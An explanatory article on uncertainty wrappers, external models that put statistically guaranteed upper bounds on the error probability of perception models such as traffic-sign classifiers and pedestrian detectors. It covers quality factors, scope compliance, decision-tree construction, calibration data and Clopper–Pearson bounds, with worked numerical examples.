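# Uncertainty wrappers: external, situation-aware uncertainty estimates for data-driven models

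## What problem are uncertainty wrappers meant to solve?

An uncertainty wrapper is a separate model that engineers place around a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each of its outputs is to be wrong. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a software engineering institute in Kaiserslautern, Germany, developed the method from 2018 onwards for safety-related systems. Pedestrian detection is one of their recurring examples. A car's camera-based detector misses people more often in fog than in clear air, but the car still has to act on each image as it arrives.

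Developers usually describe a detector's reliability with a single number, its error rate on a set of test images. Suppose a detector misses 2% of the pedestrians in such a test. If 90% of the pedestrians stand in clear air, where it misses 1%, and the rest stand in fog, it must miss 11% of those in fog. The 2% is correct as an average but fits neither situation. A car that plans with it takes too much risk in fog and brakes more cautiously than necessary on a clear day. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes using the overall error rate as the estimate for every output as a naive approach.

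Recent measurements show the same effect in real detectors. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, took the object detector YOLOv8x and set its score threshold, the score above which a detection counts, so that it should miss no more than 20% of the objects in an image. With one threshold for all weather it missed 25.1% in fog. A threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36% at night. (These figures cover all types of object, vehicles included.)

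Averaging over object types can hide the problem completely. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors. One of them, YOLO11m, scored slightly better in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682) on a measure that reflects both objects found and false alarms. But its score for people fell by 10%. Better scores for buses and trucks made up the difference, and the foggy images contained only 23 buses. The detector found 55% of the people in the clear images, 45% in fog and 36% at night. The clear and foggy images come from different datasets, so differences in streets or cameras may explain some of the gap between them.

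### What "wrong" means

A *data-driven model* is a model whose behaviour is learned from data instead of programmed by hand. Engineers can check a brake controller's code against a written description of what it must do, but nobody can write a comparable description of what a pedestrian looks like. Developers specify the expected behaviour only through sample cases, as Fraunhofer IESE's web page *Artificial Intelligence* explains, so they cannot guarantee that the model will always behave as intended. The *data-driven component* is the part of the system that contains the model and passes its outputs to the rest, such as the software that plans the braking.

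A model's output can be wrong in several ways, which rarely matter equally. A *failure mode* is one stated way of being wrong. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), the failure mode is that the model's answer differs from the traffic sign in the image, as when it outputs "stop" for a speed limit. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a car-following function in which a model estimates how much grip the road gives the vehicle in front. If the estimate is too low, the following car underestimates how hard the vehicle in front can brake and keeps too short a gap, whereas an estimate that is too high only makes the gap longer than necessary. The controller therefore needs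 the probability that the estimate is too low. A general error probability would mix the dangerous mistake with the harmless one, just as a pedestrian detector's overall error rate would mix overlooked people with false alarms.

In this literature, *uncertainty* is the probability *u* that an output is wrong in the stated failure mode, and certainty is its complement, *c* = 1 − *u*. Since nobody knows this probability exactly, a wrapper reports an upper bound on it, called a *dependable estimate*, at a given *confidence level*, such as 99%. A 99% confidence level means that if engineers repeatedly drew fresh calibration data (held-out, representative examples) and computed the bound each time, the bound would be at least as high as the true error rate in at least 99% of the draws. This confidence level is unrelated to the "confidence" score that many models attach to their answers.

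Because the uncertainty is a bound on the failure probability, a high value can come from a poor model or from having too few examples of the situation. In the car-following study, Groß, Adler and colleagues point out that a failure probability of 100% means the output is definitely wrong, while an uncertainty of 100% means only that one cannot tell whether it is wrong.

### Why not use the model's own score?

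Most classifiers and detectors already output a score with each answer, but a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. In *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI*, Michael Kläs of Fraunhofer IESE (2018) warned that the score can suffer from overfitting if the algorithm derives it from the same data used to build the model. The model has adapted to those examples and makes fewer mistakes on them than on new ones, so the score comes out too high. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2019) opens with two overconfident mistakes by an image classifier, which labelled one picture "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and another "stone wall" with 88%.

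How misleading the scores are depends heavily on the model. Mahin and colleagues compared detection scores with the share of detections that were correct. For the three YOLO detectors, the average gap stayed below 0.03 in every kind of weather. For Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, it was 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain, and for the transformer-based DETR it rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. Bad weather therefore doesn't make every model's scores useless. But the YOLO result is less reassuring than it looks, because the comparison includes only objects that the detector reported. A pedestrian it overlooks gets no box and no score. Taylor and colleagues also note that a miss leaves no trace at run time.

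Engineers can also correct the scores afterwards against held-out data, which is called calibration. This addresses much of the complaint about training data, but it does not supply missing information. A score depends only on the model's input, and Kläs argued that a good answer and a good estimate of its uncertainty need different inputs. For example, knowing that an image has low resolution does not help anyone recognise the object in it, but it does indicate that recognition is more likely to fail. Many learning algorithms drop such information while building the model because it adds variance without improving the answers. Other useful information never reaches the model, such as a rain sensor's reading, the time of day or the car's position.

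To estimate a neural network's uncertainty, researchers commonly propose deep ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, or Bayesian neural networks, which use probability distributions over the network's weights. Both require a lot of computation, and their estimates generally carry no statistical guarantee, according to Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*. The estimates may still be good on average, but a safety engineer who must argue that a risk stays below some limit needs to know how far off they might be, and these methods do not provide that by themselves.

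### Two jobs, two models

Gerber and colleagues call it *in-model estimation* when the model itself supplies the uncertainty along with its answer, and *outside-model estimation* when an independent model supplies it. Uncertainty wrappers take the second approach, which Gerber and colleagues present as a case of separation of concerns, the software principle that each part of a program should have one job. Kläs had mentioned both this approach and the alternative of training a single model to give accurate answers and accurate uncertainties together.

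Uncertainty wrappers treat the data-driven model as a black box, so a carmaker can put one around a detector that it bought and whose internals it cannot inspect. The estimate can be based on factors people can name, such as rain or distance, so an expert can judge whether it makes sense for uncertainty to rise where it does. Because the error rates come from data not used in training, ordinary statistical methods can bound them.

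Taylor and colleagues did not build a wrapper, but their experiment gives some idea of how much outside information can help. They left the detector and its scores unchanged and added only a weather label, which they used to set a separate threshold for each kind of weather. The detector then missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects in every kind of weather, including fog, and so stayed within its 20% limit. However, this approach needs a source for the label at run time, and their attempts to estimate the weather from the camera image alone failed to identify fog.

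The main weakness of the external design is that someone has to think of the relevant factors and the system has to measure them. If two images match in rain, light and distance, an estimate based on those factors will be the same for both, even if a parked van hides half of the pedestrian in one of them. The detector's own score might well drop for that image. Designers can make the estimate less separate from the model by including the model's output as another factor. Jöckel and colleagues did this for a model that classifies blood cells, and the estimates improved on their baseline.

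Conformal prediction also offers statistical guarantees. It uses held-out data to turn a model's outputs into sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability, and Jöckel and colleagues class it, like wrappers, as an external method with such guarantees. They preferred a wrapper because they wanted an uncertainty estimate for each single answer, whereas conformal prediction works best with sets or ranges. The argument about guarantees therefore applies mainly to uncorrected in-model scores, and much less to other alternatives to wrappers. Wrappers have the particular advantage of combining a bound on the uncertainty of each answer with readable facts about the situation.

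### Where the uncertainty comes from

A wrapper's designer has to know which facts to look for. The method is based on a classification that Kläs and his colleague Vollmer proposed in 2018, which arranges three sources of uncertainty like the layers of an onion.

*Model fit*, at the core, is the error that remains when the model works on good input in the conditions it was built for, and ordinary testing measures it. For example, a traffic-sign classifier trained on few examples of a rare sign will sometimes confuse it with another, even in a sharp, well-lit picture.

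The next layer out is *input quality*, which the 2018 papers call data quality. Rain, backlight or dirt on the lens makes the input worse and errors more frequent. In Kläs's overview, this layer accounts for the difference between the uncertainty that model fit explains and the uncertainty that testers observe. Estimating it requires finding out how the error rate changes with input quality.

The outermost layer is *scope compliance*. Every model has a *target application scope*, the range of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. If a classifier was tested on German traffic signs and a car uses it in the United States, its German error rates can't be used to predict how well it will do there. A system can guard against this by monitoring, for example by comparing its GPS position with the borders of the intended region. A model can also fall out of scope over time, even in the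 same place. Kläs notes that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017 alone.

The boundary between the outer two layers depends on how the developer defines the scope. Gerber and colleagues defined the scope of their pedestrian detector as a vehicle in a German urban environment, with pedestrians up to 25 metres away, in a wide variety of weather. Bad weather is then a matter of input quality, and the calibration data must contain enough of it. The detectors of Mahin and colleagues had trained only on clear daytime scenes. If their developers had declared clear daytime as the scope, fog would have been outside it, and error rates measured in clear weather would no longer have applied.

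Most of the machine-learning literature instead divides uncertainty into *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise that no further knowledge removes, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could reduce. The Lamarr Institute's article *Uncertainty estimation* gives a medical example of aleatoric uncertainty, in which experts looking at the same image disagree about where healthy tissue ends and diseased tissue begins. *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2023) says that authors often don't define uncertainty or its causes consistently.

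The categories in the two divisions do not correspond one to one. Fog may hide a pedestrian's outline, which is aleatoric, and the training data may also have included too few foggy scenes, which is epistemic. Both can contribute to the model missing the same pedestrian. The aleatoric/epistemic split is more useful for deciding whether to collect more data. Kläs and Vollmer's division suits an engineer who needs something to measure, since each layer has its own activity: testing, recording input quality, and checking the limits of the scope.

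### Origin of the method

The classification appeared in 2018 at a workshop on the safety engineering of AI. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the wrapper itself, with a conceptual model, the underlying mathematics and an example from traffic-sign recognition. In 2020 Kläs and Lisa Jöckel added a framework for building wrappers, which they demonstrated on pedestrian detection. Published applications were all automotive until the blood-cell study of November 2023. In January 2024 the German standards body DIN published DIN SPEC 92005, on quantifying uncertainty in machine learning, which includes a practical classification of uncertainty sources and uses wrappers among its examples. According to Fraunhofer IESE's article *DIN SPEC 92005*, the institute helped to develop the document and Kläs was deputy chairman, so it is not an independent endorsement.

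## How does a wrapper arrive at an estimate for one input?

Suppose a car is driving through a German town in the rain. Its camera photographs a traffic sign 30 metres ahead, and a classifier outputs "speed limit 50". The wrapper passes this output on unchanged and adds an upper bound on the probability that it is wrong.

Four component models produce that bound. The *quality model* determines the values of the quality factors, which are measurable features of the situation, such as rain, distance and dirt on the lens, that affect how often the classifier errs. The *quality impact model* turns those values into an uncertainty. The *scope model* collects facts, such as the car's GPS position, that help determine whether the classifier is being used where its makers intended, which is called the target application scope. The *scope compliance model* turns those facts into a probability that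 the classifier is being used within that scope. The wrapper then combines the uncertainty with the scope probability.

None of the four deals with model fit separately. The error rates in the quality impact model include every mistake the classifier made within its scope, even those on sharp, well-lit pictures, so they already account for model fit.

### Information from outside the classifier

The classifier receives only the camera image, while the wrapper also uses rain and GPS readings. *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering* (Bandyszak, Jöckel and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference this makes with a simplified example, and a poster by Kläs and Jöckel, *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, adds numbers to it. The classifier reports a speed limit of 50 in three situations, distinguished only by their GPS and rain readings. At a dry location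 in Mannheim, the wrapper's uncertainty bound at 99.99% confidence is 0.2%. At the same coordinates with 7 millimetres of rain per hour, it is 1.7%. In dry weather in New York, it is 100%, because the developers intended the classifier for Germany.

Groß and colleagues worked with nine factors that can degrade a picture of a traffic sign: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. Several of these are easier to detect in the image than with a separate sensor. According to Gerber and colleagues, a quality model could detect rain with a rain sensor or with a neural network trained for the purpose. Such a network is another data-driven model, though, and will sometimes be wrong.

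A wrong factor value leads to the wrong error rate. This does less harm if the engineers ran the same quality model on the calibration data, because the error rate for dry pictures then already includes some rainy pictures misclassified as dry. That protection is missing if the engineers calibrated with perfect factor values and the car has only noisy ones. Gerber and colleagues took the exact distances and weather for their pedestrian study from the simulator that generated the images, but a real car would have to measure them. Distance is particularly difficult because a detector that has overlooked a pedestrian cannot provide the distance to that pedestrian, so radar or another sensor would have to supply it.

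The factors depend on the application. For blood cells, Jöckel and colleagues used the strength of the fluorescent signals that laboratories use to tell cell types apart. They expected very weak and very strong signals to be easier to classify than those in between.

### From the factors to a leaf

The quality impact model is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one factor. Each input follows one path through the tests to a leaf. The leaf holds one uncertainty, *u*<sub>q</sub>, an upper bound that engineers calculate from the classifier's mistakes on calibration data that reached the same leaf.

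A small tree for the traffic-sign classifier might look like this (the numbers are invented):

- The sign is at most 40 metres away.
  - Rain is at most 2 mm per hour: uncertainty 0.006.
  - Rain is above 2 mm per hour: uncertainty 0.034.
- The sign is more than 40 metres away.
  - The lens is clean: uncertainty 0.05.
  - The lens is dirty: uncertainty 0.21.

The sign in the example is 30 metres away, so if the rain sensor measures 5 mm per hour, the image reaches the leaf with a bound of 0.034. The state of the lens doesn't affect this result because the tree doesn't test it for nearby signs. Dirt may still matter at short range. The data may have contained too few dirty lenses to show an effect, or rain may have separated good images from bad ones better than dirt did. In either case, the bound applies to a mixture of clean and dirty lenses.

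An engineer who wants to know why an estimate is high can look at the input's path through the tree. Suppose another image gets an uncertainty of 0.21, and its path shows that the sign was more than 40 metres away and the lens was dirty. In the neighbouring leaf, which covers signs at that distance seen through a clean lens, the uncertainty is only 0.05. Dirt therefore accounts for most of the difference, and cleaning the lens is the obvious thing to try. Experts can also check the whole tree before anyone drives with it. If it gave dirty lenses a lower uncertainty than clean ones, they would suspect the data.

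However, the path describes a statistical pattern, which need not be causal. If lenses get dirty mostly on winter roads, where the sun is low and signs are harder to read anyway, cleaning the lens would not bring the uncertainty all the way down to 0.05. The path explains why the wrapper puts a picture in a group where mistakes are common, but not why the classifier got that particular picture wrong.

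Gerber and colleagues showed an example tree for pedestrian detection in the slides for their study. Before any test, the uncertainty is 28%. The first test splits the cases into a group with 13% uncertainty and a group with 46%, and two more rounds of tests produce eight leaves with uncertainties between 5% and 93%. The tree shows the uncertainty at every branching point, so an engineer can see which test raised the estimate and by how much.

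Jöckel and colleagues tried a variant with two trees for each cell type, one for cells that the classifier had assigned to that type and one for all other cells. An expert can then see separately what makes the classifier's "yes" or "no" for that type doubtful.

The sharp tests that make a tree readable also make its estimates jump. In the pedestrian example, the uncertainty is 16% for a person 11.450 metres away and 43% for a person 11.451 metres away, with everything else equal. One millimetre cannot affect a detector's performance that much. Gerber and colleagues argue that the jump does not invalidate the estimates statistically. They are right, because each estimate applies to a whole group of cases. But the jump is a nuisance in a moving car, because if the measured distance fluctuates slightly around the boundary, the estimate will flip between 16% and 43% from one image to the next.

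Gerber and colleagues tested five methods that give smoother estimates than an ordinary decision tree. One of them, a fuzzy decision tree, sends an input down several branches at once and gives each branch a weight. In their worked example, a pedestrian 8.76 metres away belongs half to a leaf with an uncertainty of 0.38, a quarter to one with 0.08 and a quarter to one with 0.24, so the weighted average is 0.27. Small changes in distance now cause only small changes in the estimate, but an engineer has to look at three paths to explain it. In the worst case, the number of leaves involved doubles with each level of the tree, reaching 256 for a tree of height eight. All five smoother methods also underestimated the detector's error rate far more than the ordinary tree did. Gerber and colleagues call the choice a trade-off that depends on the application. For a safety function that needs an upper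 bound, their results favour the ordinary tree, even though its estimates jump.

### The probability of being in scope

The leaf's uncertainty is valid only for inputs from the target application scope, since the calibration data came from there. The wrapper therefore needs the probability *s* that the current input belongs to that scope.

According to Groß and colleagues, the scope compliance model can get this probability by checking fixed boundaries, such as Germany's borders, or by calculating how similar the current data are to the development data. A boundary check gives a yes or no, so *s* is 1 or 0 for that factor. Both halves of the wrapper can use the same measurement. In the pedestrian study, distance is a quality factor up to the scope's 25-metre limit, and beyond that it puts the input out of scope.

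Some wrappers have no scope model, which amounts to setting *s* to 1. Jöckel and colleagues left out the scope model because all their blood samples came from the intended scope. They suggested the patient's age and sex, or the usual range of the signals, as scope factors for later use.

Even inside Germany, a classifier can fall out of scope over time as sign designs and street scenes change. A value such as 0.99 has to allow for these changes. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) write that developers usually cannot derive this value from statistics alone, and propose combining records of how the system has been used with the judgement of domain experts. Others have looked for a continuous value that can be calculated while the system is running. For example, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues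 (2023) compare recent inputs with the training data in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*.

### Combining the two numbers

An output can be correct in two ways: the input is in scope and the classifier gets it right, or the input is out of scope and the classifier gets it right anyway. The total probability of a correct output is therefore

P(correct) = P(correct | in scope) × *s* + P(correct | out of scope) × (1 − *s*).

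The leaf gives a value for the first product. Within the scope, the classifier is right with probability at least 1 − *u*<sub>q</sub>.

There is no comparable value for the classifier's performance outside the scope. To measure it, someone would need a representative sample of everything the developers did not intend: foreign signs, future signs, hand-painted signs in private car parks. Kläs and colleagues note that there are infinitely many such inputs and that nobody can reasonably test them in a representative way. Kläs and Sembach had dealt with this in 2019 by assuming the worst, namely that outputs are never correct outside the scope. The second product is then zero, and the wrapper's estimate is

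*u* = 1 − *s* × (1 − *u*<sub>q</sub>).

For the image in the example, *u*<sub>q</sub> is 0.034. With a scope probability of 0.99, the chance of a correct output is at least 0.99 × 0.966, or about 0.956, and the uncertainty is about 0.044.

The same formula can be written as *u* = *u*<sub>q</sub> + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *u*<sub>q</sub>), which shows how much each half of the wrapper contributes. The leaf contributes 0.034, and doubt about the scope adds just under 0.01. If an engineer finds 0.044 too high, the rain is the first thing to look at, because on a dry day the leaf would contribute only 0.006 and the total would be about 0.016, most of it from the scope. In New York *s* is 0, so *u* is 1 whatever the leaf contains.

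The assumption is conservative because it can only raise the estimate. A classifier trained on German signs would probably recognise many Austrian ones. If it were right on 80% of the inputs outside its scope, the uncertainty in the example would be about 0.036 instead of 0.044. The excess is at most 1 − *s*, so it is small when the car is almost certainly in scope. If *s* is 0.5, however, the estimate cannot fall below 50% even if the classifier works perfectly well in the new surroundings, and a car that relies on the estimate will have to slow down or ignore the classifier unnecessarily.

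For the same reason, no estimate can be lower than 1 − *s*, even with a better classifier or more calibration data. The 0.2% in the Mannheim example is possible only if the wrapper's estimated probability of being in scope is at least 99.8%.

The worst-case assumption does not protect against a wrong value of *s*. Suppose the scope compliance model gives 0.99 when the true probability is 0.9. The estimate stays at 0.044, but the correct value of *s* would give 0.131, about three times as much. This error is more worrying because the scope probability is usually based on much less data than the leaf.

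The formula also assumes that the scope probability and the error rate within the scope can be estimated separately. It applies the same *s* to every leaf unless the designers make the scope probability depend on the quality factors. If signs with an unfamiliar design appear mainly at roadworks, and most roadworks take place at night, a dark image is less likely to be in scope than an average one, and an *s* of 0.99 is too high for it. A scope factor such as the region can also affect how often the classifier errs within the scope. The leaf's error rate, which is an average over all regions, is then too low for some of them.

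### How confident is the combined estimate?

The leaf's uncertainty is a bound at some confidence level, say 99%. If *s* is a known number, the combined estimate has the same confidence level, because it is too low only when the leaf's bound is too low.

If *s* is also a bound calculated from data, either of the two bounds can be wrong. Each is wrong in at most 1% of repeated draws of the data, so one or both are wrong in at most 2%, and the combined estimate is guaranteed with only 98% confidence. Using independent data for the two bounds barely changes this (0.99 × 0.99 is 98.01%). Engineers who want 99% confidence overall can calculate each bound at 99.5%, but this loosens both bounds and raises the final estimate. Statisticians call this adjustment the Bonferroni correction, and Farhad and colleagues apply it to the repeated tests in their own method.

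Kläs and colleagues omit this correction in a related calculation. They combine an upper bound on a classifier's failure rate with a lower bound on the share of those failures that a monitor detects. Each bound holds with 99.99% confidence, and they claim the same confidence for the result, but their derivation guarantees only 99.98%. The permitted chance that the result is wrong is therefore 0.02% rather than 0.01%, and every further bound adds to it.

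No such correction is available when *s* comes from expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues ask that the experts' estimates be pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level. At 99.99%, an expert's figure may be too optimistic at most once in ten thousand judgements, which is very hard to check because no expert has a track record that long. In such a wrapper, the 99.99% covers the sampling error in the leaf, while the accuracy of the scope probability depends on the experts who estimated it.

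## How is a wrapper built, and what does its guarantee say?

To build a wrapper, engineers first decide which mistakes to count. Kläs and colleagues use the example of a car that must stop at stop signs. The dangerous failure is overlooking a sign, so engineers can measure it using only pictures that contain a stop sign. Engineers also define the target application scope at this stage, because it determines which cases belong in the data. Groß and colleagues chose a roadworthy passenger car driving in Germany as the scope, and treated changing weather and a steamed-up lens as part of normal operation.

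Next, the engineers choose the quality factors, preferably with people who know the application. Laboratory staff sort blood cells by looking at plots of signal strengths, in which cells of one type form clusters. Jöckel and colleagues used this practice to derive two factors, namely how densely other cells surround a cell in the plot and how many cells in its cluster the classifier assigned to the same type. Together, these gave the best estimates for natural killer cells, which the classifier handled less well than B and T cells. Adding the percentile rank of each signal instead made those estimates worse. An extra factor can make estimates worse because the tree may split on a pattern that exists only in the training data.

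The engineers then run the model on their data and label each output right or wrong. For a traffic sign, they can simply compare the output with the true sign, but for a detector they need a rule for what counts as correct. Gerber and colleagues compared the box that the detector drew around a pedestrian with the true box from the simulator. They divided the area that the boxes share by the total area that they cover, and counted the detection as correct if the result was at least 0.25. This threshold is lenient, because a box of exactly the right size passes even if it is shifted sideways by 60% of its width. A threshold of 0.5, which is common in detection benchmarks, allows a shift of only a third. They also left out pedestrians who were less than half inside the image, so their bounds do not apply to someone just coming into view.

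A wrapper estimates how often the classifier disagrees with the human labels, which can themselves be wrong. In one blood sample, Jöckel and colleagues concluded that the classifier had identified the natural killer cells correctly and the manual labels were wrong. The wrapper still gave the disputed cells a high uncertainty, because people commonly label such cells as they were labelled in this sample.

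### Growing and pruning the tree

The engineers now have a table in which each row lists one case's quality factor values and whether the output was right. They grow the decision tree from the training part of this table, usually with CART (classification and regression trees), a standard algorithm from 1984. CART tries every factor and every threshold, and keeps the split that best separates right outputs from wrong ones. Groß and colleagues measured the separation with the Gini index, which is 2*p*(1 − *p*) for a group with error rate *p*. The index is zero when all outputs in the group are right or all are wrong, and highest when half are wrong.

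For example, a set of 1,000 pictures with 100 errors has a Gini index of 0.18. Splitting it by rain gives 800 dry pictures with 40 errors (index 0.095) and 200 wet ones with 60 errors (index 0.42). The average index, weighted by group size, is 0.16. Splitting the set by the state of the lens gives two groups of 500 with 45 and 55 errors, and the average stays at almost 0.18. CART therefore splits by rain first and repeats the search within each of the two groups. Groß and colleagues let their tree grow to a depth of eight, which means at most eight tests before a leaf.

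The new tree's training error rates are too optimistic to use as estimates. Suppose a classifier fails on 10% of pictures whatever the conditions, and a tree has 256 leaves with 20 training pictures each. By luck alone, about 31 of those leaves will contain no errors, and an algorithm that searches for groups with few errors will find more. The engineers therefore keep the tests, discard the training error rates and send the calibration data through the tree. These data must be new to both the tree and the classifier.

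The engineers prune leaves that receive very few calibration cases, so that the branching point above becomes a leaf with more cases. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 cases per leaf. Jöckel and colleagues required 200 in the wrapper for lymphocytes (a group of white blood cells) and 50 in the wrappers for their subtypes. Pruning by the number of cases does not bias the bounds, but pruning by the number of errors would, because the engineers could then keep leaves that had few errors by chance.

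### Training data and calibration data

Training data determine only where the tree splits. A badly placed split makes the estimates less useful, but the bounds remain valid because they come from the calibration data. The training data can therefore cover all conditions evenly, so that CART has enough examples of the rare ones. In a realistic sample, dense fog might be so rare that CART would never split on it. Gerber and colleagues varied the weather uniformly for training. Groß and colleagues added each of their nine image defects to the training pictures at low, medium and high intensity.

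In the calibration data, by contrast, the mix of conditions affects the result. Suppose one leaf contains both near and distant signs, and the classifier fails on 1% of the near ones and 8% of the distant ones. If 80% of the signs in that leaf are distant in real traffic, the true error rate is 6.6%. Calibration data with equal numbers of each would suggest 4.5%, and any bound close to that figure would be too low. For this reason, Groß and colleagues cut a run of ten images from each series in the calibration and test data, starting at a random point in the car's approach to the sign.

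The mix of cases only has to match the mix seen in operation within each leaf. If the tree has a separate leaf for fog, engineers can collect extra foggy pictures for it without distorting any bound, as long as those pictures are typical of fog on the road. This helps because cases with serious quality problems can be sparse in a representative sample and hard to collect, as Kläs noted in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*.

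Existing datasets often lack the necessary information too. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which Groß and colleagues used, contains series of photographs taken as a car approaches a sign, but no record of the weather or the state of the lens. *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering* recommends using data with labelled quality defects or, if none exist, adding the defects artificially (augmentation).

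*Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation* (Jöckel and Kläs, 2019) presents a software framework for altering images and applies it to the German benchmark. The framework can change the object (dirt on the sign), the surroundings (rain or darkness) or the sensor (a dirty lens). It records each change, and these records supply the values of the quality factors. To keep the combinations realistic, it uses conditional probabilities (the probability of one condition given another) and known facts about the context. For example, low sun should not appear in a picture set at midnight.

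Groß and colleagues used a variant of this framework. They combined street locations from OpenStreetMap with historical records from the German weather service to generate 2.7 million realistic settings. Each series of photographs received one randomly chosen setting, so conditions such as rain stayed the same across its images, although motion blur and artificial backlight could change. They did this 28 times for each of the 392 calibration series, which produced 10,976 series. The 28 versions of a series all show the same sign from the same angles, so they provide less information than 28 independent recordings would.

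Gerber and colleagues instead generated the whole scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A simulated car drove through a town while the software recorded every pedestrian who crossed the road ahead and how much of each pedestrian was hidden. For the calibration and test data, they drew the weather at random from ten years of observations. The three datasets contained about 1.2 million, 402,000 and 401,000 cases.

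Synthetic images have improved since these studies. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) presents 105,500 synthetic images of 211 types of German traffic sign, including rare ones introduced in 2020. A generative neural network produces the dirt and wear on each sign, while a physical model calculates the lighting, so researchers can vary one condition at a time and measure how the classifier responds. The collection is therefore well suited to growing a decision tree, but less suitable for calibration as it stands, because an average of 500 images per type does not reflect how often drivers meet each sign.

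A bound calculated from simulated rain applies only to simulated rain. Even if the weather statistics are realistic, the classifier may fail more or less often in real rain. Groß and colleagues expected the accuracy gains in their study to carry over to natural images because the augmentation was so realistic. That is plausible for a comparison between two methods, but a safety bound requires the error rates themselves to carry over. NRTK's *Validation and Trust*, the documentation of a toolkit for altering test images, recommends the toolkit for uses such as early robustness screening and training. It rules out precise predictions of real-world performance and advises adding representative data for safety-critical systems. Synthetic data can therefore help build a wrapper's tree, but the final calibration needs real recordings, or at least evidence that the classifier fails equally often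 on synthetic and real data.

### From errors to an upper bound

Suppose *n* calibration cases reach a leaf, and the classifier gets *k* of them wrong. The observed error rate, *k*/*n*, cannot be the upper bound because it falls below the true rate about half the time. The engineers need the highest true rate that could still plausibly produce *k* or fewer errors.

If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The probability of seeing at most *k* errors is

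P(at most *k* errors) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* cases are the errors. This probability falls as *p* rises, because a bad classifier rarely makes few mistakes. The upper bound *u* is the value of *p* at which the probability has fallen to α, which is 1 minus the confidence level. At 99.9% confidence, α is 0.001. Any error rate above *u* would produce *k* or fewer errors less than once in a thousand draws. Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.

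The bound holds at the stated confidence whatever the true error rate *p* is. It falls below *p* only if the number of errors is so small that the probability of seeing that many or fewer, given *p*, is less than α. Counts that low occur in less than a fraction α of draws, so the bound is at least as high as *p* in at least 99.9% of draws.

If a leaf contains no errors, only one term of the sum remains, and the condition becomes (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup> = α. The bound is then

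*u* = 1 − α<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For 200 cases without an error at 99.9% confidence, this gives 1 − 0.001<sup>1/200</sup>, or about 3.4%. Other values of *k* have no such simple formula, but statistical software computes *u* immediately.

| Calibration cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
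| 100,000 | 400 | 0.4% | 0.47% |

The leaf with 4 errors in 1,000 cases gets a smaller upper bound on its error rate than the leaf with none in 200, because 200 cases are too few to rule out an error rate of 2 or 3%.

Kläs and colleagues base their bound on a binomial confidence interval, which can be computed with several formulas. The Clopper–Pearson interval is called exact because its confidence never falls below the stated level, while that of some approximations does, especially when errors are rare. The usual textbook approximation adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed error rate. For a leaf without errors, both the rate and the standard error are zero, so the upper bound would be zero too.

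In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues want to show with 99.99% confidence that the classifier overlooks fewer than 0.2% of signs. With 100,000 test pictures, an error rate of 0.2% would mean 200 overlooked signs. But because the claim requires 99.99% confidence, the classifier must overlook fewer than 149 in the test.

Raising the confidence level increases the bound only moderately. For 200 cases without an error, the bound is 2.3% at 99% confidence, 3.4% at 99.9% and 4.5% at 99.99%, so a hundredfold reduction in the risk that the bound is too low roughly doubles the bound. Getting a smaller bound requires far more data. Even with no errors, it takes 688 cases to get below 1% at 99.9% confidence, and about 6,900 to get below 0.1%.

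### Finer leaves or tighter bounds

Each extra split makes the cases within a group more alike but leaves fewer of them. For example, a further test might divide the leaf with 4 errors in 1,000 cases and a bound of 1.5% into two leaves of 500. In the best case, all four errors fall into one leaf. The bound of the leaf without errors then drops only to 1.4%, while the bound of the other rises to 2.9%. If the test is useless and each leaf gets two errors, both bounds rise to 2.2%.

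The same perfect split helps much more in a large leaf. With 400 errors in 100,000 cases, the bound is 0.47%. If the split puts all the errors in one half, the bound becomes 0.014% for the half without errors and 0.93% for the other. A car can then rely on the classifier with far less caution in the half without errors. How detailed a tree should be therefore depends on how much calibration data the engineers have.

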